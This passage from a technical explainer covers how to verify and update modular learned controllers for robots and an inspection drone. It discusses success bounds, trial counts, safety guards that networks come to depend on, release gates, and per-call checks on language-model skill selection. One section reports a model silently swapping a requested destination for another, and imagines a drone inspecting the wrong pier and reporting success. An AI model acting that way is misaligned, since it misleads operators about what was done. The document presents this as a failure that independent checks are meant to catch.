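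Long chains need very reliable modules. If each module succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a chain of five succeeds 95.1 per cent of the time (0.99⁵), but a chain of twenty succeeds only 81.8 per cent of the time. For a chain of twenty to reach 95 per cent, each module must succeed about 99.74 per cent of the time (0.95^(1/20)), or fail at most about once in 390 runs. Splitting a task into more modules may make each one easier to learn, but each must also be more reliable.

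The bound also counts both crashes and harmless time-outs as failures, so it is not a safety figure. A bound of 0.95 on success allows up to 5 per cent of flights to end in a crash. Many crash-avoidance requirements would be far stricter, and a designer would need to calculate a separate bound for them.

### Planning around a weak module

Neary and colleagues' method also works backwards from a target for the whole task. An optimiser finds a route through the high-level model and the lowest module success rates that would let the route meet the target. The method then trains the module furthest below its required rate, tests it and updates the model. If a module uses up its training budget without reaching its required rate, the optimiser treats the rate the module reached as its limit and looks for another route.

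The method was tested in a simulated labyrinth with 1,600 states, where touching lava ended the run and each move had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. The target was to reach the exit with probability 0.95. The shortest route used four modules and passed through rooms containing lava. The module for one of those rooms needed a success rate of 0.97 but reached only 0.88 before its training budget ran out. The method then switched to a longer route around the lava, using five modules that each needed a success rate of 0.99. Five modules at that rate give an overall success probability of 0.951, just above the target.

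The modules together needed fewer than two million training steps, whereas a single network for the whole labyrinth needed about thirty million. Neary and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the designer had given the modular system the start and end of each part of the task. The whole system's measured success rate closely matched the high-level model's prediction.

Neary and colleagues extended the experiments in 2023. When the modules received only camera-like images of their surroundings, the one in the lava room reached 0.94. The high-level model predicted 0.91 for the whole route, and the method again produced a route around the lava. In a version with a ball rolling through the labyrinth, the modules met the target after 450,000 steps, while a single network had not met it after more than 13 million.

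The team then arranged six rooms into four different labyrinths. By the fourth, the system had a trained module for every room on its route, so the team could calculate a success bound without taking any steps in the new labyrinth. This is the most useful result for a company with many similar jobs, such as inspecting bridges of a few standard designs. The bound holds only if each room affects the ball in the same way wherever it appears, and the equivalent condition is easier to meet in a simulator than at a real bridge.

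### How many trials a bound needs

The theorem uses the modules' true success rates, but a designer has only test results. A module that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing n trials in a row. This chance first drops below 5 per cent at n = 299, so a designer needs 299 trials without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is under 1 per cent.

Neary and colleagues ran each labyrinth module 300 times and used the observed success rate as their estimate. A module that fails 3 times in 300 has an estimated success rate of 0.99, but the true rate could be as low as about 0.974 at the same level of confidence. If all five modules on a route had that lower rate, which is unlikely, the route would succeed 88 per cent of the time instead of 95.

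Stricter requirements take more trials. Showing that a module succeeds with probability at least 0.9974 takes about 1,170 failure-free trials, or more than 23,000 for a chain of twenty modules. Pooling the trials requires far fewer. If the twenty modules' success rates multiplied to less than 0.95, the chance of every module completing 59 trials without failure would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. So 59 failure-free trials of each module are enough to support a success rate of at least 0.95 for the chain.

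But 59 clean flights of the whole mission would show the same thing, so splitting the task saves no trials the first time. It saves trials later, when a team replaces one module. The team can run 59 trials of the new module and keep the old results for the other nineteen, provided the new module ends in states that the next module's tests covered.

The choice of starting states also matters. Neary and colleagues picked theirs at random, which measures average success, but the theorem requires the success rate from the worst entry state. Suppose the gust module always succeeds except when it starts near one corner of the pier, where it fails half the time. If that corner makes up 5 per cent of the entry states, random trials will average a 97.5 per cent success rate. But if the transit module always finishes at that corner, the gust module will succeed only half the time. Neary and colleagues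 acknowledge that random trials give only rough estimates of the lower bound, especially when a module has infinitely many possible entry states.

### A ground robot on loose gravel

Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, tried the method on a Warthog, a wheeled robot that had to drive around a building to a goal. Each module drove the robot from one location and heading to another. The robot could start up to 3 metres and 0.5 radians from the module's ideal starting point and had to finish within 1 metre and 0.4 radians of the module's goal. These margins let the next module start wherever the last one finished.

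The team trained the modules in a fast simulator that gave them the robot's exact position. They then tested the chain in a slower simulator that ran the robot's real software, with noisy sensors and delays, and finally on the robot itself.

On the first route, module 4 succeeded in 90 of 100 simulated trials, short of its listed requirement of 0.95. The paper's six listed requirements multiply to 0.903, below the overall target of 0.95, so module 4's requirement is too low if all six modules run in sequence. After more training, the module succeeded in 100 of 100 trials, which raised the product of the modules' estimated success rates to 0.951. Four runs on the real robot and five in the slower simulator then followed almost identical paths.

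The team next put a barricade across the route. The method planned a path round the other side of the building, reused two modules and trained four new ones. The new chain succeeded in all five trials in the slower simulator, but then failed on the robot. Module 8 never turned the robot to the required final heading, probably because the simulator didn't reproduce how the robot turned on loose gravel.

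The theorem put a bound on success in the simulator, so the failure doesn't contradict it. The five successes were weak evidence, since a chain that fails 45 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of passing five trials in a row. The repair is better evidence for the advantage of modules. The team could see which module had failed, so they relaxed the limits on its starting and finishing headings and retrained it along with its two neighbours. The robot then completed the task consistently. The neighbours needed retraining because their own entry and exit conditions had changed, so even a local repair meant retraining three of the six modules.

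### Causes that several modules share

Gravel affected one module, but wind or a failing sensor can affect all of them. Suppose a designer leaves wind out of the drone's state, and each of five modules always succeeds on calm days but only 60 per cent of the time on gusty ones. If one test day in forty is gusty, each module's average success rate is 99 per cent, and the formula appears to guarantee 95.1 per cent for the chain. On a gusty day, the chain's success rate is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent.

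The bound fails because the requirement didn't hold from every entry state. Two drones at the same position and speed had different chances of success depending on the wind, which the state didn't include. The gust module's entry conditions avoid part of this problem by limiting the wind speed, but only if the tests include many flights close to that limit.

Over a whole year, the shared cause may do less harm than this suggests. If one day in forty is gusty both in testing and in use, the chain succeeds on 97.7 per cent of flights, which is better than the formula's figure because the failures fall on the same few days. A chain's failure rate can't exceed the sum of its modules' failure rates, as long as the test conditions match those in use. When the conditions differ, the chain can fail much more often. If half the days at the bridge are gusty, for example, the same chain succeeds on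 only 54 per cent of flights.

Shared causes of failure do much more harm when one module backs up another. Suppose the network flies the drone too close to the pier on one pass in 100, and the monitor misses one in 100 of those errors. If the two failures are independent, the drone gets into danger once in 10,000 passes. But if half of the network's errors come from a faulty distance sensor that the monitor also uses, and the monitor therefore misses all of those, the rate is about one in 200, fifty times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Testing the network and the monitor separately would not reveal it, so a designer should test them together while deliberately feeding both a wrong distance.

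### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, objects more broadly to judging a system by its parts. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, and that many accidents result from interactions between components that all meet their specifications. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought it most likely that the jolt of the legs unfolding caused the touchdown sensors to send a brief signal, and that the software mistook this for a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still above the ground. The sensors behaved as engineers expected, and the software met its written requirements.

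In that case, a trigger acted on the wrong event, and the descent controller and the shutdown code could both have passed separate tests. The probability method can miss the same kind of failure, because it multiplies the failure rates of the modules on its map and has no rate for an interaction that nobody included.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, apply similar reasoning to robots and vehicles that contain large learned models. They argue that good results for a single model don't show that the whole system is safe, because uncertainty and meaning can get lost each time one component passes information to another. For instance, a vision module that reports "pedestrian" should also report where and when the observation holds, how uncertain it is and in what conditions it is reliable. Otherwise the planner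 may treat a guess as a fact, even though the message is correctly formatted.

Zheng and colleagues propose a contract for each component, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Engineers then check that each component's assumptions follow from the guarantees of the others. Suppose the transit module guarantees that the drone will arrive within 3 metres of the pier at less than half a metre per second. The gust module assumes both of these and also a tilt below 5 degrees. No module guarantees the tilt, and the check exposes this gap before the first flight. Zheng and colleagues add that a team can replace a learned component without verifying the whole system again if the new one keeps to the same contracts. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

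### Combining proofs with tests

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for applying contracts. Its main example is a car that must brake before it hits the vehicle in front. One component estimates the distance, and its contract is that the estimate is accurate to within a stated error. A second decides when to brake, and its contract is that it orders full braking below a danger threshold that depends on speed. A third applies the brakes, and its contract is that full braking slows the car by a stated amount. A proof that a computer can check must then show that these contracts together keep the car from getting too close.

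The tool accepts different kinds of evidence for different contracts. Engineers can prove the controller's contract in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They can measure the brakes separately and enter the result as an assumption. The car estimates its distance to the vehicle in front by taking the median of three readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned model. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy when the vehicle in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate however wrong the camera is. The engineers therefore have to test only the remaining conditions, such as a motorcycle ahead or a snowstorm.

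By a rough calculation, a thousand failure-free tests spread over all driving situations would show a failure rate below about 0.3 per cent. If the proof covers 70 per cent of those situations, a thousand failure-free tests in the other 30 per cent would show a rate below about 0.3 per cent there, and about 0.09 per cent overall. In case studies of the braking system and a drone, Vin and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees than they could by testing each system as a whole with the same amount of computing.

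Here a proof removes part of the work, so splitting makes even the first round of testing more efficient, unlike in the chain of twenty modules. Splitting also makes hidden assumptions easier to find, because the tool records which test, proof or assumption supports each claim. For example, if dirt on the bumper can cover both the radar and the laser, a reviewer can see which claims depend on those sensors.

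But contracts answer only part of Leveson's objection. A contract stating that the touchdown signal appears only on the ground would have exposed the lander's problem, but only if someone had thought to write it. The guarantees from Vin and colleagues' tests also hold only for the mix of roads, weather and traffic that engineers specify for the simulator, and that mix could likewise omit loose gravel.

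### Proving what a learned module will do

Random trials can miss the worst entry state, whereas a proof can cover every entry state at once. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, do this for learned controllers that take the form of decision trees, which choose a command by comparing measurements with a series of thresholds. The method starts with a box containing every possible starting state and repeats these steps:

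1. It cuts the box along the tree's thresholds, so that the controller gives a single command throughout each piece.
2. It calculates where each piece could be one time step later, rounding outwards so that the new boxes leave no possible state out.
3. It checks whether any of the new boxes extends beyond the safe region.

Because of the rounding, a verdict of "safe" is a proof, while a verdict of "unsafe" may be a false alarm.

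The team applied this to CartPole, a standard simulated task in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced. They could not verify any of the controllers they examined as safe for the full 200 steps, even though the controllers had almost perfect average scores, and they could verify one for only 27 steps. Some of the controllers may be safe despite failing verification, but the result still shows that a high average score proves little about the worst case.

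When a controller fails the check, König and colleagues trace the failure back to the states that led to it and start half of the next training runs there. On CartPole, this raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, still less than half of the target. The method worked much better on a task where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, it turned an unsafe controller into one that provably reached the top within 200 steps from every starting position. The 60 runs include two versions of each starting controller, so they are weaker evidence than 60 independent runs.

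A proof of this kind would let a designer set a module's success probability to 1 in the high-level model, with no sampling error. But both tasks have only a few state variables and exactly known equations without random disturbances, so they are far simpler than flying in gusts beside a pier.

Proofs are also possible for neural networks. Zheng and colleagues describe tools that can handle networks of the size often used for control, and cite a safety proof for an emergency braking system whose controller learned by trial and error. PX4's flight network has only 3,236 parameters, so it may be small enough for such a proof. Modeling the air would be harder, because the proof would cover only gusts within the limits the designer set in the model.

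## Training and updating a module inside its limits

Every proof or trial of a network applies to only one version of it. Before training, the designer of the gust module has to decide whether to have the guards on while the network learns. After the team retrains the network, someone has to decide whether the new version may fly.

### What a guard does to the network's experience

If a network learns by trial and error in a simulator and the team adds a guard only after training, the network learns what happens when a drone hits the pier, but not what happens when a guard overrides its commands. In operation it may keep issuing commands that the guard blocks. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) describes how frequent corrections can carry the robot far from its intended path, because the filter puts safety ahead of the task. This is roughly what happened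 to the warehouse robot that completed only 44 per cent of its jobs when its filter was added after training.

If the guard is on from the start, the network trains under the conditions in which it will work. On a real robot, this may be the only acceptable way to train. But the guard also hides the network's mistakes. Suppose the drone is 0.8 metres from the pier and the network commands full speed towards it. The monitor discards the command and the fallback controller flies the drone clear, so the training data link a command to fly at the pier with a safe state. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that after a full takeover the robot moves the same way whatever the network proposed. Training therefore gets little information about which change to the command would have avoided the takeover.

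The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a third option, which is to keep the guard on and also give the network a signal about it, such as a penalty whenever the guard acts.

### Networks that come to need their guard

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared these options in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 networks, using the same 88 set-ups with ten different random seeds each. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two and in three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the craft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The guard enforces a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches and is about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.

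The team used four guards. Two were Simplex switches and two were action filters. One of each kind was "explicit", with a safe set that engineers had written down in advance, and the other was "implicit", working out whether a state was safe by simulating the fallback controller from there. After training, the team tested every network with its guard on and with it off. These are the results for two-dimensional docking with PPO, a training algorithm that learns only from the current network's own attempts:

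| Guard during training | Penalty for using it | Success, guard on | Success, guard off | Steps over a limit per attempt, guard off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Explicit Simplex | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Implicit Simplex | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Implicit Simplex | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Explicit filter | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Explicit filter | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
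| Implicit filter | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Implicit filter | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

With three of the four guards, the unpenalised networks did well until the team switched the guard off. With the fourth, the explicit Simplex switch, removing the guard hardly changed success, but the networks then exceeded a speed limit for about two-thirds of each attempt. A test for dependence on a guard therefore has to count violations as well as successes.

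The penalty helped in most cases, but networks using the implicit Simplex switch still depended on the guard. The penalty may have been too small. Each step under the guard's control subtracted 0.001 points, while docking earned 1. Those penalised networks used the guard on 108 steps per attempt, so they lost only about a tenth of a point. Hamilton and colleagues left the study of penalty size for later work.

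Chance also had a large effect. For comparison with each of the four guards, the team trained ten networks without a guard but with a penalty for breaking the limits. Although no guard was used in training or testing these networks, the four groups' success rates ranged from 68 to 93 per cent. The gap between 92 and 73 per cent in the table could therefore be mostly chance. The fall from 92 to 34 per cent is much stronger evidence, because it compares the same ten networks with the guard on and off. Even within one set-up, some random seeds produced networks that depended on the guard and others did not.

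In three dimensions, networks trained with the implicit Simplex switch and a penalty did not become dependent on the guard. They succeeded 89 per cent of the time with it and 92 per cent without it. Networks trained without the penalty succeeded 50 per cent of the time with the guard and 44 per cent without it, so they had not learned the task reliably. On the pendulum, most of the networks rarely triggered the guard and worked equally well without it.

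Hamilton and colleagues tried replacing each blocked command in the training data with the command the guard had sent instead, so that the network would learn the right answer. Networks trained this way with PPO docked in at most 3 per cent of attempts. The textbook recommends using the executed command to train the critic, the part of the training system that estimates how good each command is. Hamilton and colleagues' version also changed the data from which the policy itself learned.

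Dependence on the guard removes a layer of protection, even if the guard is always on in operation. Suppose a guard fails independently in one intervention out of 1,000, perhaps because the fallback controller starts late. The unpenalised networks with the implicit Simplex switch needed 137 interventions per attempt, so about 13 per cent of attempts would include a failure. The penalised networks with the explicit switch needed about one, which would reduce the figure to about 0.1 per cent. Hamilton and colleagues found that training without a guard, with a penalty for violations, was the most reliable method overall. Where exploration itself has to be safe, they recommend a guard with a penalty.

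### Training through the filter that will be used

Several studies in 2026 assumed that the filter stays on permanently and asked how to train a network that works well with it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that a network trained through a perfect filter can eventually learn the best safe policy. A perfect filter blocks every command from which harm could become unavoidable and leaves all others unchanged, so it never alters a command that the best safe policy would give. The proof doesn't cover real filters, which block some safe commands and miss some unsafe ones.

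Wu and colleagues tested the idea on simulated four-legged robots playing a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. The team first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to force these violations, then trained the playing network with that filter in place. The trained robots won 76.5 per cent of their games and avoided violations in 90 per cent.

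The team also added the same filter to robots that had been trained without it, using four other methods. The share of games without a violation rose by 3 to 22 percentage points, but no win rate changed by more than 7.4 points, and all the win rates stayed far below 76.5 per cent. In a version with one attacker and one defender, robots trained by three of the four methods won less often with the filter, and the best of these fell from 68 to 46 per cent. Against a human opponent, a real robot trained through the filter completed its task in 70 per cent of rounds in each role. Each role had only ten rounds, and the rival robots had no filter, so those trials can't separate the value of training through a filter from that of having one.

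In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison, changing only whether the network trained through the filter. On a simulated driving task, networks trained through the filter had an average score of 19.2 and no violations. Those not trained through it scored 9.0 and were safe in 98.4 per cent of episodes. Each figure comes from only three seeds, but the gap in score is large. The same method kept a simulated humanoid out of protected areas in 99.95 per cent of 4,096 walks, compared with 80 per cent for an unfiltered network, while retaining 97 per cent of the unfiltered score. The filter is itself a neural network, so the 99.95 per cent is a measured rate with no formal guarantee.

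*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) used a much heavier penalty for overrides than Hamilton and colleagues did. Its networks balance simulated pendulums and drones, choosing each command and how long to hold it. Each override subtracts 100 points, while everything else in a step can add at most 18. The network's input also includes whether the guard acted on the previous step. Networks trained with SAC, an algorithm that reuses old data, ended up never triggering the guard. But the SAC results come from a single seed, and Hamilton and colleagues found that dependence on the guard varies from seed to seed.

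The two studies disagree about how well PPO works with a guard. In Hamilton and colleagues' tests, PPO benefited from a guard more than SAC did, but in Haroon and colleagues' pendulum task, it either issued commands as often as possible or kept running into the guard. SAC almost never learned to dock in the 2022 tests, even without a guard, so that comparison is weak evidence of how SAC responds to guards in general. A designer would have to try both algorithms on the task at hand.

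A controller trained with a filter doesn't have to depend on it afterwards. *CBF-RL* (2025) filters a humanoid's commands only during training in simulation, also shapes the reward to favour safe commands, and reports that the trained network stays safe without the filter. Running without a filter is useful on a robot with little spare computing power, but the robot loses the guard's protection in states that training never covered. For the gust module, the better plan is to train with the guard and a substantial penalty, test in simulation with the guard off, and then fly with it on.

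### Learning on a real robot without falling

Simulators leave things out, as the ground robot on loose gravel showed, so some teams let the network keep learning on the real machine. A guard then has to prevent damage from the first attempt onward. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes how Google did this with a four-legged robot. A "recovery policy" takes over from the learning network whenever the robot is close to falling, for example because its body is too low or tilted too far. An approximate model then predicts the robot's motion, and the network regains control only if all the predicted states are safe.

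The robot learned to walk with little energy and to walk with its left and right feet close together, both from scratch and without falling. It fell four times while learning to balance on two legs, which it had already practised in simulation. Training also penalised the network for triggering the recovery policy. As the network learned the energy-saving task, the recovery policy's share of use dropped from 20 per cent to nearly zero. In two-legged balancing, the share dropped only from about 82.5 to 67.5 per cent.

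Yang gives no fall count for training without the recovery policy, so we don't know how many falls it prevented. The recovery policy is also learned, with a reward for regaining stability quickly. In the Simplex architecture, the guarantee comes from a fallback controller that engineers can analyse, but here it comes from tests in which the team ran a random policy on the real robot and adjusted the takeover limits to prevent falls. A legged robot can survive four falls but a drone over a river can't, so the drone's retreat module should stay conventional even while its gust module is learning.

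### Training a module not to undo earlier work

A guard can also protect progress. The warehouse robot that kept dropping its item was following a behaviour tree correctly, but its movement network had no reason to hold on. Rietz and colleagues derive the missing limit from the tree itself. They number the modules in the order in which the job should advance. Let Ωᵢ be the set of states in which the tree runs module i, and S₀ the states in which the whole job is done. While module i is running, the robot must stay in

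Cᵢ = Ωᵢ ∪ Ωᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ Ωₙ ∪ S₀

The robot may stay at its present stage or move on to a later one, but may not return to an earlier one. If every module obeys this limit and leaves its region within a fixed time, the robot is certain to finish the job. For example, the movement network may not let go of an item it is carrying, because that would send control back to the grasping network.

Blocking only the commands that would break the limit at once isn't enough. In the team's simulation of a point steering round a forbidden area, the area has a slope beside it on which commands have no effect, so a point that moves onto the slope is bound to slide in. Rietz and colleagues therefore estimate a value V for each state x:

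V(x) = min[ l(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u)) ]

Here l(x) is positive only when x is inside Cᵢ, and f(x, u) is the state that follows command u. V is positive only if some series of commands keeps the robot inside Cᵢ from then on, so V is not positive anywhere on the slope. A network trained on recorded movements learns a version of this value for each command, and commands with negative values are blocked during training.

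The team also tried penalising lost progress without blocking any commands. The robot trained this way completed 83 per cent of its jobs, compared with 78 per cent with neither measure and 93 per cent with the limits in place during training. It dropped an item in 14 per cent of episodes. Adding the limits after training reduced its completion rate only to 82 per cent, but reduced the unpenalised robot's rate to 44 per cent. Limits added after training seem to do little harm to a network that has already learned to avoid what they block.

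The limits also made learning faster. The placing network settled after about 13 million steps instead of 22 million, because it no longer had to try the many commands that release the item. The first estimator needed five million recorded steps before training could begin, a small addition to the 100 million used to train the movement network. But an estimator's accuracy depends on its recordings, and Rietz and colleagues name too little data as the method's main weakness.

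### Deciding whether to release a new version

After some months of inspections, the team may retrain the gust module on the winds recorded during them. Retraining produces no list of what has changed, and the new version may be worse. Qin and colleagues tested two safeguards on their simulated two-armed robot. A release gate compares the new version with the current one before the robot uses it, and rollback restores the previous version if performance drops after release.

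The team retrained the robot's networks thirteen times on each of four seeds. In three of the thirteen rounds, they replaced the new version with a damaged one, made by adding random noise to the networks' parameters. The gate ran the new and current versions for 30 fresh episodes each, and accepted the new one if its average reward was no more than 10 per cent lower. It rejected all twelve damaged versions. This was close to certain, because the team had chosen noise meant to lower the reward by more than the gate allowed, and the actual drop was 16 to 36 per cent.

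The gate's refusal rate for undamaged versions is more informative. It averaged 22.5 per cent, with rates of 0, 0, 40 and 50 per cent on the four seeds. Some of those refusals may have been right, since ordinary retraining can also make a network worse.

Rollback was less reliable. It restored the old version when reward fell more than 15 per cent below the median of the last three rounds. It caught nine of the twelve damaged versions and raised no false alarms. All three misses were on one seed, where reward fell by only 6 to 13.4 per cent. In a further test with at most two-fifths of the original noise, rollback never acted. It also comes late for a drone, because the bad version has already flown beside the pier. It makes sense only as a second check after a gate.

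Both safeguards can miss a slow decline. The gate compares each version only with the one before it, so five updates that each lose 9 per cent would all pass, for a combined loss of 38 per cent. Also comparing each new version with a fixed reference would catch this decline.

Qin and colleagues' gate also measured only reward. A gate for the gust module should count limit violations and guard interventions too, since a new version could earn the same reward by relying more on the guard. A gate of 30 flights can catch a badly damaged network, but even if all 30 went well, the true failure rate could be nearly 10 per cent, which is too high for a module in a long chain.

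### What to recheck in the other modules

In Qin and colleagues' design, each module has its own parameters, so retraining one leaves the others unchanged. After another module is retrained, the transit module will still issue the same command in any given state, but it may have to work in a different set of states.

The team therefore has to check the retreat module first, because it runs next. This means comparing the new gust module's final states with the ones that the retreat module's tests covered, and testing again where they differ. In Rietz and colleagues' training method, each later module likewise learns from starting states that the earlier modules produce. When an early module changes, the later ones may start from states they never practised in, and the estimators that protect progress may have no recordings of those states.

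When the network is updated, a guard built on the Simplex principle needs no new proof, provided that the drone, its fallback controller and the limits on the network's commands stay the same. Learned filters may carry over too. Zhang and colleagues froze their filter and trained a new network through it. On the driving task, the new network scored 18.5, against 19.2 for the original, again with no violations. But alarms tuned to the old network's behavior need updating. The comparison networks behind the confidence trigger must be retrained, and an alarm for frequent reversals needs a new threshold.

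Qin and colleagues cite earlier work on "undeclared consumers", parts of a system that use a component's output without anyone having recorded it. A wind estimate based on the drone's tilt is one example. If a new network tilts the drone differently in the same gust, the wind trigger will fire at a different point. Qin and colleagues planned an automatic check that a module's inputs and outputs match those of its neighbours, but the released code doesn't contain one. Even a working check would not detect a shifted wind estimate, so a team updating a module also has to fly the whole mission in simulation with the new module in place.

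The same links complicate rollback. Suppose the team retrains the transit module to suit the new gust module, then finds a fault in the gust module. Restoring only the old gust module would pair it with the retrained transit module, a combination nobody has tested. The version record should therefore list which versions the team tested together, so that the team can restore them as a set.

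## When a general AI model chooses the modules or serves as one

The selectors described so far choose among a few modules for one known job. In 2026, several robotics teams gave this choice to a large language model, which reads a request in ordinary words and picks skills from a list to carry it out. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls such systems agentic robots. A general model can also command a robot's movements directly. According to the survey, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this on 42 simulated tasks without training for them. It succeeded 22.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 19.3 per cent for the best specially trained policy in the comparison. It still failed more than three times in four, which is a good reason to have the model call tested skills instead of moving the robot itself.

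### Skills with declared conditions

*HoloAgent-0* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2026) gives each skill a name, parameters for the language model to fill in, preconditions and an expected effect. A running skill reports its progress, its confidence, any failure and whether the robot can recover from it. The language model turns a request into a series of skill calls and revises the series when a report shows a problem. Each call can run conventional code or a neural network.

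Such a skill is much like an option, with the preconditions as its initiation set. It adds an expected effect, which separate code can use to check whether the skill succeeded. The confidence report is a weaker safeguard if it comes from the network moving the robot, because it is then not independent.

The bridge drone might have this list:

| Skill | The model fills in | Preconditions | Expected effect |
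|---|---|---|---|
| Take off | Height | On the ground, battery above 40% | Hovering at that height |
| Fly to | A named place | In the air, battery above 30% | Hovering within 3 m of the place |
| Inspect | A pier | Within 3 m of the pier, wind below 6 m/s | Pass complete, hovering 6 m from the pier |
| Land | Nothing | Hovering, speed below 0.5 m/s | Down, with motors off |

Suppose an operator types "inspect pier 2, then land", and the model calls the four skills in the order of the table. Each skill's precondition holds when the model calls it, and the drone stays within its speed and tilt limits. But after the inspection the drone is over the river, and the landing skill lowers it into the water. The original behaviour tree couldn't make this mistake, because it had a single module that returned to the bank and landed. Dividing that module into two skills gave the model more freedom and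 made a harmful order possible.

A call can also send the drone to the wrong place. If a painter is hanging from a rope at pier 2, the drone may hit the rope even while the inspection skill keeps it at the usual distance from the concrete. Adding "above the landing pad" to the preconditions for landing would prevent the drone from landing in the river, but nothing in the list concerns people.

*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports a small case in which a real robot arm stacked blocks. The arm had a collision when two steps were in the wrong order, but not when they were in the safe order. In the matching simulation, a conventional planning program had chosen the unsafe order, while a language model trained on safety rules chose the safe one. Language models can therefore remove ordering mistakes as well as introduce them. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026)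 uses this ability by instructing its model to look for a safe order before giving up on a request.

### A check on every call

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, tested whether better information is enough to prevent bad calls, or whether separate code has to check each call. In simulation, a drone searched for an injured person and a wheeled rover then drove to the position the drone reported. A second set of tests ran the software for a humanoid and a four-legged robot that carry objects together, with stand-ins for the robots. Each set had 20 scenarios, 12 normal and 8 with a deliberate fault. The table gives the share of steps that were faulty and that the system sent to the robots anyway.

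| What the system had | Drone and rover | Humanoid and four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| No list of skills | 53% | 94% |
| List of skills | 23% | 29% |
| List and rules about order | 23% | 26% |
| List, rules and a check on every call | 0% | 0% |

The check is ordinary code, and only this code can send commands to the robots. Before each step, it confirms that:

- the robot has the requested skill;
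- the values are valid and match what the user asked for;
- the step comes next in a permitted sequence;
- the robot's current state meets the preconditions;
- any value that another robot had to supply has arrived and is usable.

In the second set, the team also ran identical plans through the system with the check off and on. The system sent out nine faulty steps out of 35 without the check and none with it. Because the plans were identical, luck in the planning can't explain the difference.

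Of the eight simulated faults, four involved an unavailable robot, two a destination outside the permitted area, and two a failure in the drone's report of the person's position. Without the check, the system sent all eight faulty commands, and six moved a robot. The other two had no effect only because the rover's navigation software rejected the malformed positions. With the check on, none of the eight commands reached a robot, and all 12 normal missions went ahead.

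Any working version of the check would have produced the zeros in the table, because the team injected the kinds of fault it tests for. Two-fifths of the missions contained a fault, so 23 to 29 per cent is not an error rate for ordinary use. The more useful finding is why so many faulty calls remained when the model had better information. A robot can become unavailable after the model has made its plan, and the injured person's position isn't known until the drone finds them, so no list given to the model beforehand can contain these facts.

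Better information also changed the kind of mistake the model made. The model was asked to carry a red cube to a rooftop helipad, which wasn't among the known places. Without a list, it invented a skill, but with the full list and rules, it changed the destination to "dropoff", a real place that the user hadn't named. A drone asked to inspect pier 7 of a six-pier bridge might similarly inspect pier 6 and report success. The check catches such substitutions only because it compares each call with the original request.

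All these results come from one small language model, gpt-5.4-mini, and the team leaves open how such substitutions vary between models. Only two missions ran on real robots. The system stops a mission when a step fails, which is fine for a rover but would leave a drone in the air. A drone's check needs a default action, such as returning to the bank, for every call it rejects.

### What a hand-written list leaves out

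The check enforces only the rules people have written. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues kept the rules manageable by permitting only four sequences of skills in each set of tests, and their model always picked the right one. Twenty skills can form 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 ordered triples, without accounting for where the robot is. Listing the permitted sequences is therefore safer than listing the forbidden ones, but the check then blocks every new combination, including harmless ones.

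*AEROS* (2026) gives each module a set of permitted actions and adds conditions that must hold at every step, whichever module is running. A good condition for the bridge drone would be "Never switch off the motors over water", and nobody would have to remember it when adding a skill.

A list can also be wrong about the skills themselves. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CABTO*, call a skill consistent if it works whenever its declared preconditions hold and changes exactly what it declares. A skill for putting an apple in a drawer is inconsistent if it works only when the drawer is open and the list omits that condition. Their system uses large AI models to draft the declarations, then tries out each skill. As published, the procedure accepts a skill after one successful trial, which can expose a badly wrong declaration but is weak evidence of reliability.

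Designers can have a model write rules on the spot for hazards that nobody listed. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) does this with RoboGuard, which reasons about the robot's surroundings, writes safety rules to suit them and makes the plan comply with them. RoboGuard might write a rule about the painter's rope, but this protection depends on a model detecting the rope. If the model misses it, there will be no rule about the rope to enforce, even if the enforcement code works perfectly.

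### One network with many skills

Vision-language-action models, such as OpenVLA, are large models that turn images and instructions into movements. Such a model can serve as one skill in a list, as in HoloAgent-0, or it can perform all of a robot's skills. In the second case, the skills share the same parameters, and no initiation set or stop condition separates them.

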